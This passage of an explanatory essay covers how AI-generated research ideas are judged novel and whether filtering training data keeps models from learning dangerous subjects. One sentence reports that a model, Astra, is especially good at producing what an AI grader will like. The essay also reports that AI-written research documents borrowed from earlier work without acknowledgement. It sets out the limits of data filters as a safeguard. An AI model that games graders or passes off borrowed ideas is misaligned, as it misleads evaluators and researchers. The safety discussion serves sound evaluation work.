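Reviewers may also rate an idea as new because they don't know its source. For *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for plagiarism in 50 research documents written by AI. The experts found that 24 per cent either paraphrased the methods of existing work or borrowed heavily from it, without acknowledgement. Ordinary reviewers have no reason to search that hard. This is the best argument for having specialists look for earlier sources before anyone calls a machine's idea new, and Xie's discovery of missing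 citations in OpenAI's manuscripts strengthens it. Leaving the search entirely to another model would be a mistake, since Mowshowitz complains that Astra is especially good at producing what an AI grader will like.

All three studies used models that are now old, so their numbers may not hold for current ones, but their designs are still useful.

Ideas that seem new individually can still be very similar to one another. Si and colleagues had their system generate about 4,000 short ideas for each topic, but only about one in twenty remained after they removed near-duplicates. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues found similar repetition across models from different companies. They asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and nearly all of the 1,250 answers compared time to either a river or a weaver.

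A rater who sees only one output may well find it original, even if many others are much like it. A test of novelty should therefore compare outputs from several models with each other as well as with the literature. This matters for forecasts of what AI will add to science. If a thousand researchers ask different chatbots for a fresh idea and receive much the same one, science gains only one idea, even though it is new to each of them.

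Testers therefore have to say which sense of "new" they are scoring. In ARC-AGI-3 the rules are new to the model, but the designers already know them, so even a perfect score doesn't show that a model can find a result nobody has found. TasteVal measures new results on problems that people have chosen. Neither requires a new concept. ARC Prize plans to release a fourth version of its test in early 2027. Faisal says it will target an "invention gap" with tasks that need new ideas. The designers will have to decide how a program can score an idea they did not think of.

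### Removing a subject from the training data

What models can do beyond their examples also matters for safety. Some developers try to keep a model from learning a dangerous subject by filtering texts about it out of the training data. If models only repeated what they had read, a thorough filter would guarantee that they lacked ability in that subject.

In the 2024 paper *Connecting the Dots*, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model further training on the distances from known cities to a city identified only by a code name. No training example said which city it was, but the answer followed from the examples, because three distances are enough to fix a point on a map. The model could say that the city was Paris and answer other questions about it.

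A filter's effect therefore depends on whether the missing fact follows from the remaining text. If it doesn't, no amount of reasoning will recover it, as may be the case for a measurement made once in a laboratory. If it does, the filter only makes the fact harder to reach, and the difficulty shrinks as models get better at reasoning.

Experiments with filters fit this account. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing text related to biological threats. The models did not learn the subject, and their other abilities did not suffer. They also withstood later training on up to 300 million tokens of text about the subject far better than models with other safeguards did. This makes filtering worth doing, especially for models that anyone can download and modify. But the filtered models could still use the missing information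 when it was in the prompt, for example because a search tool had found it.

A filter also has to catch the text it is meant to remove. When Anthropic tried filtering in 2025, the model's lead over random guessing on questions about dangerous subjects shrank by only about a third. Talkie's filter for anachronisms also missed some, although modern facts in old text should be much easier to catch.

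A developer who filters training data to keep a model from learning an ability should therefore test the model for that ability, and not assume the filter worked. The test should give the model the search tools and further training that a determined user could supply. The developer also has to repeat the test for each stronger model, because a much more capable model could work out more from the same text than one with 6.9 billion parameters.
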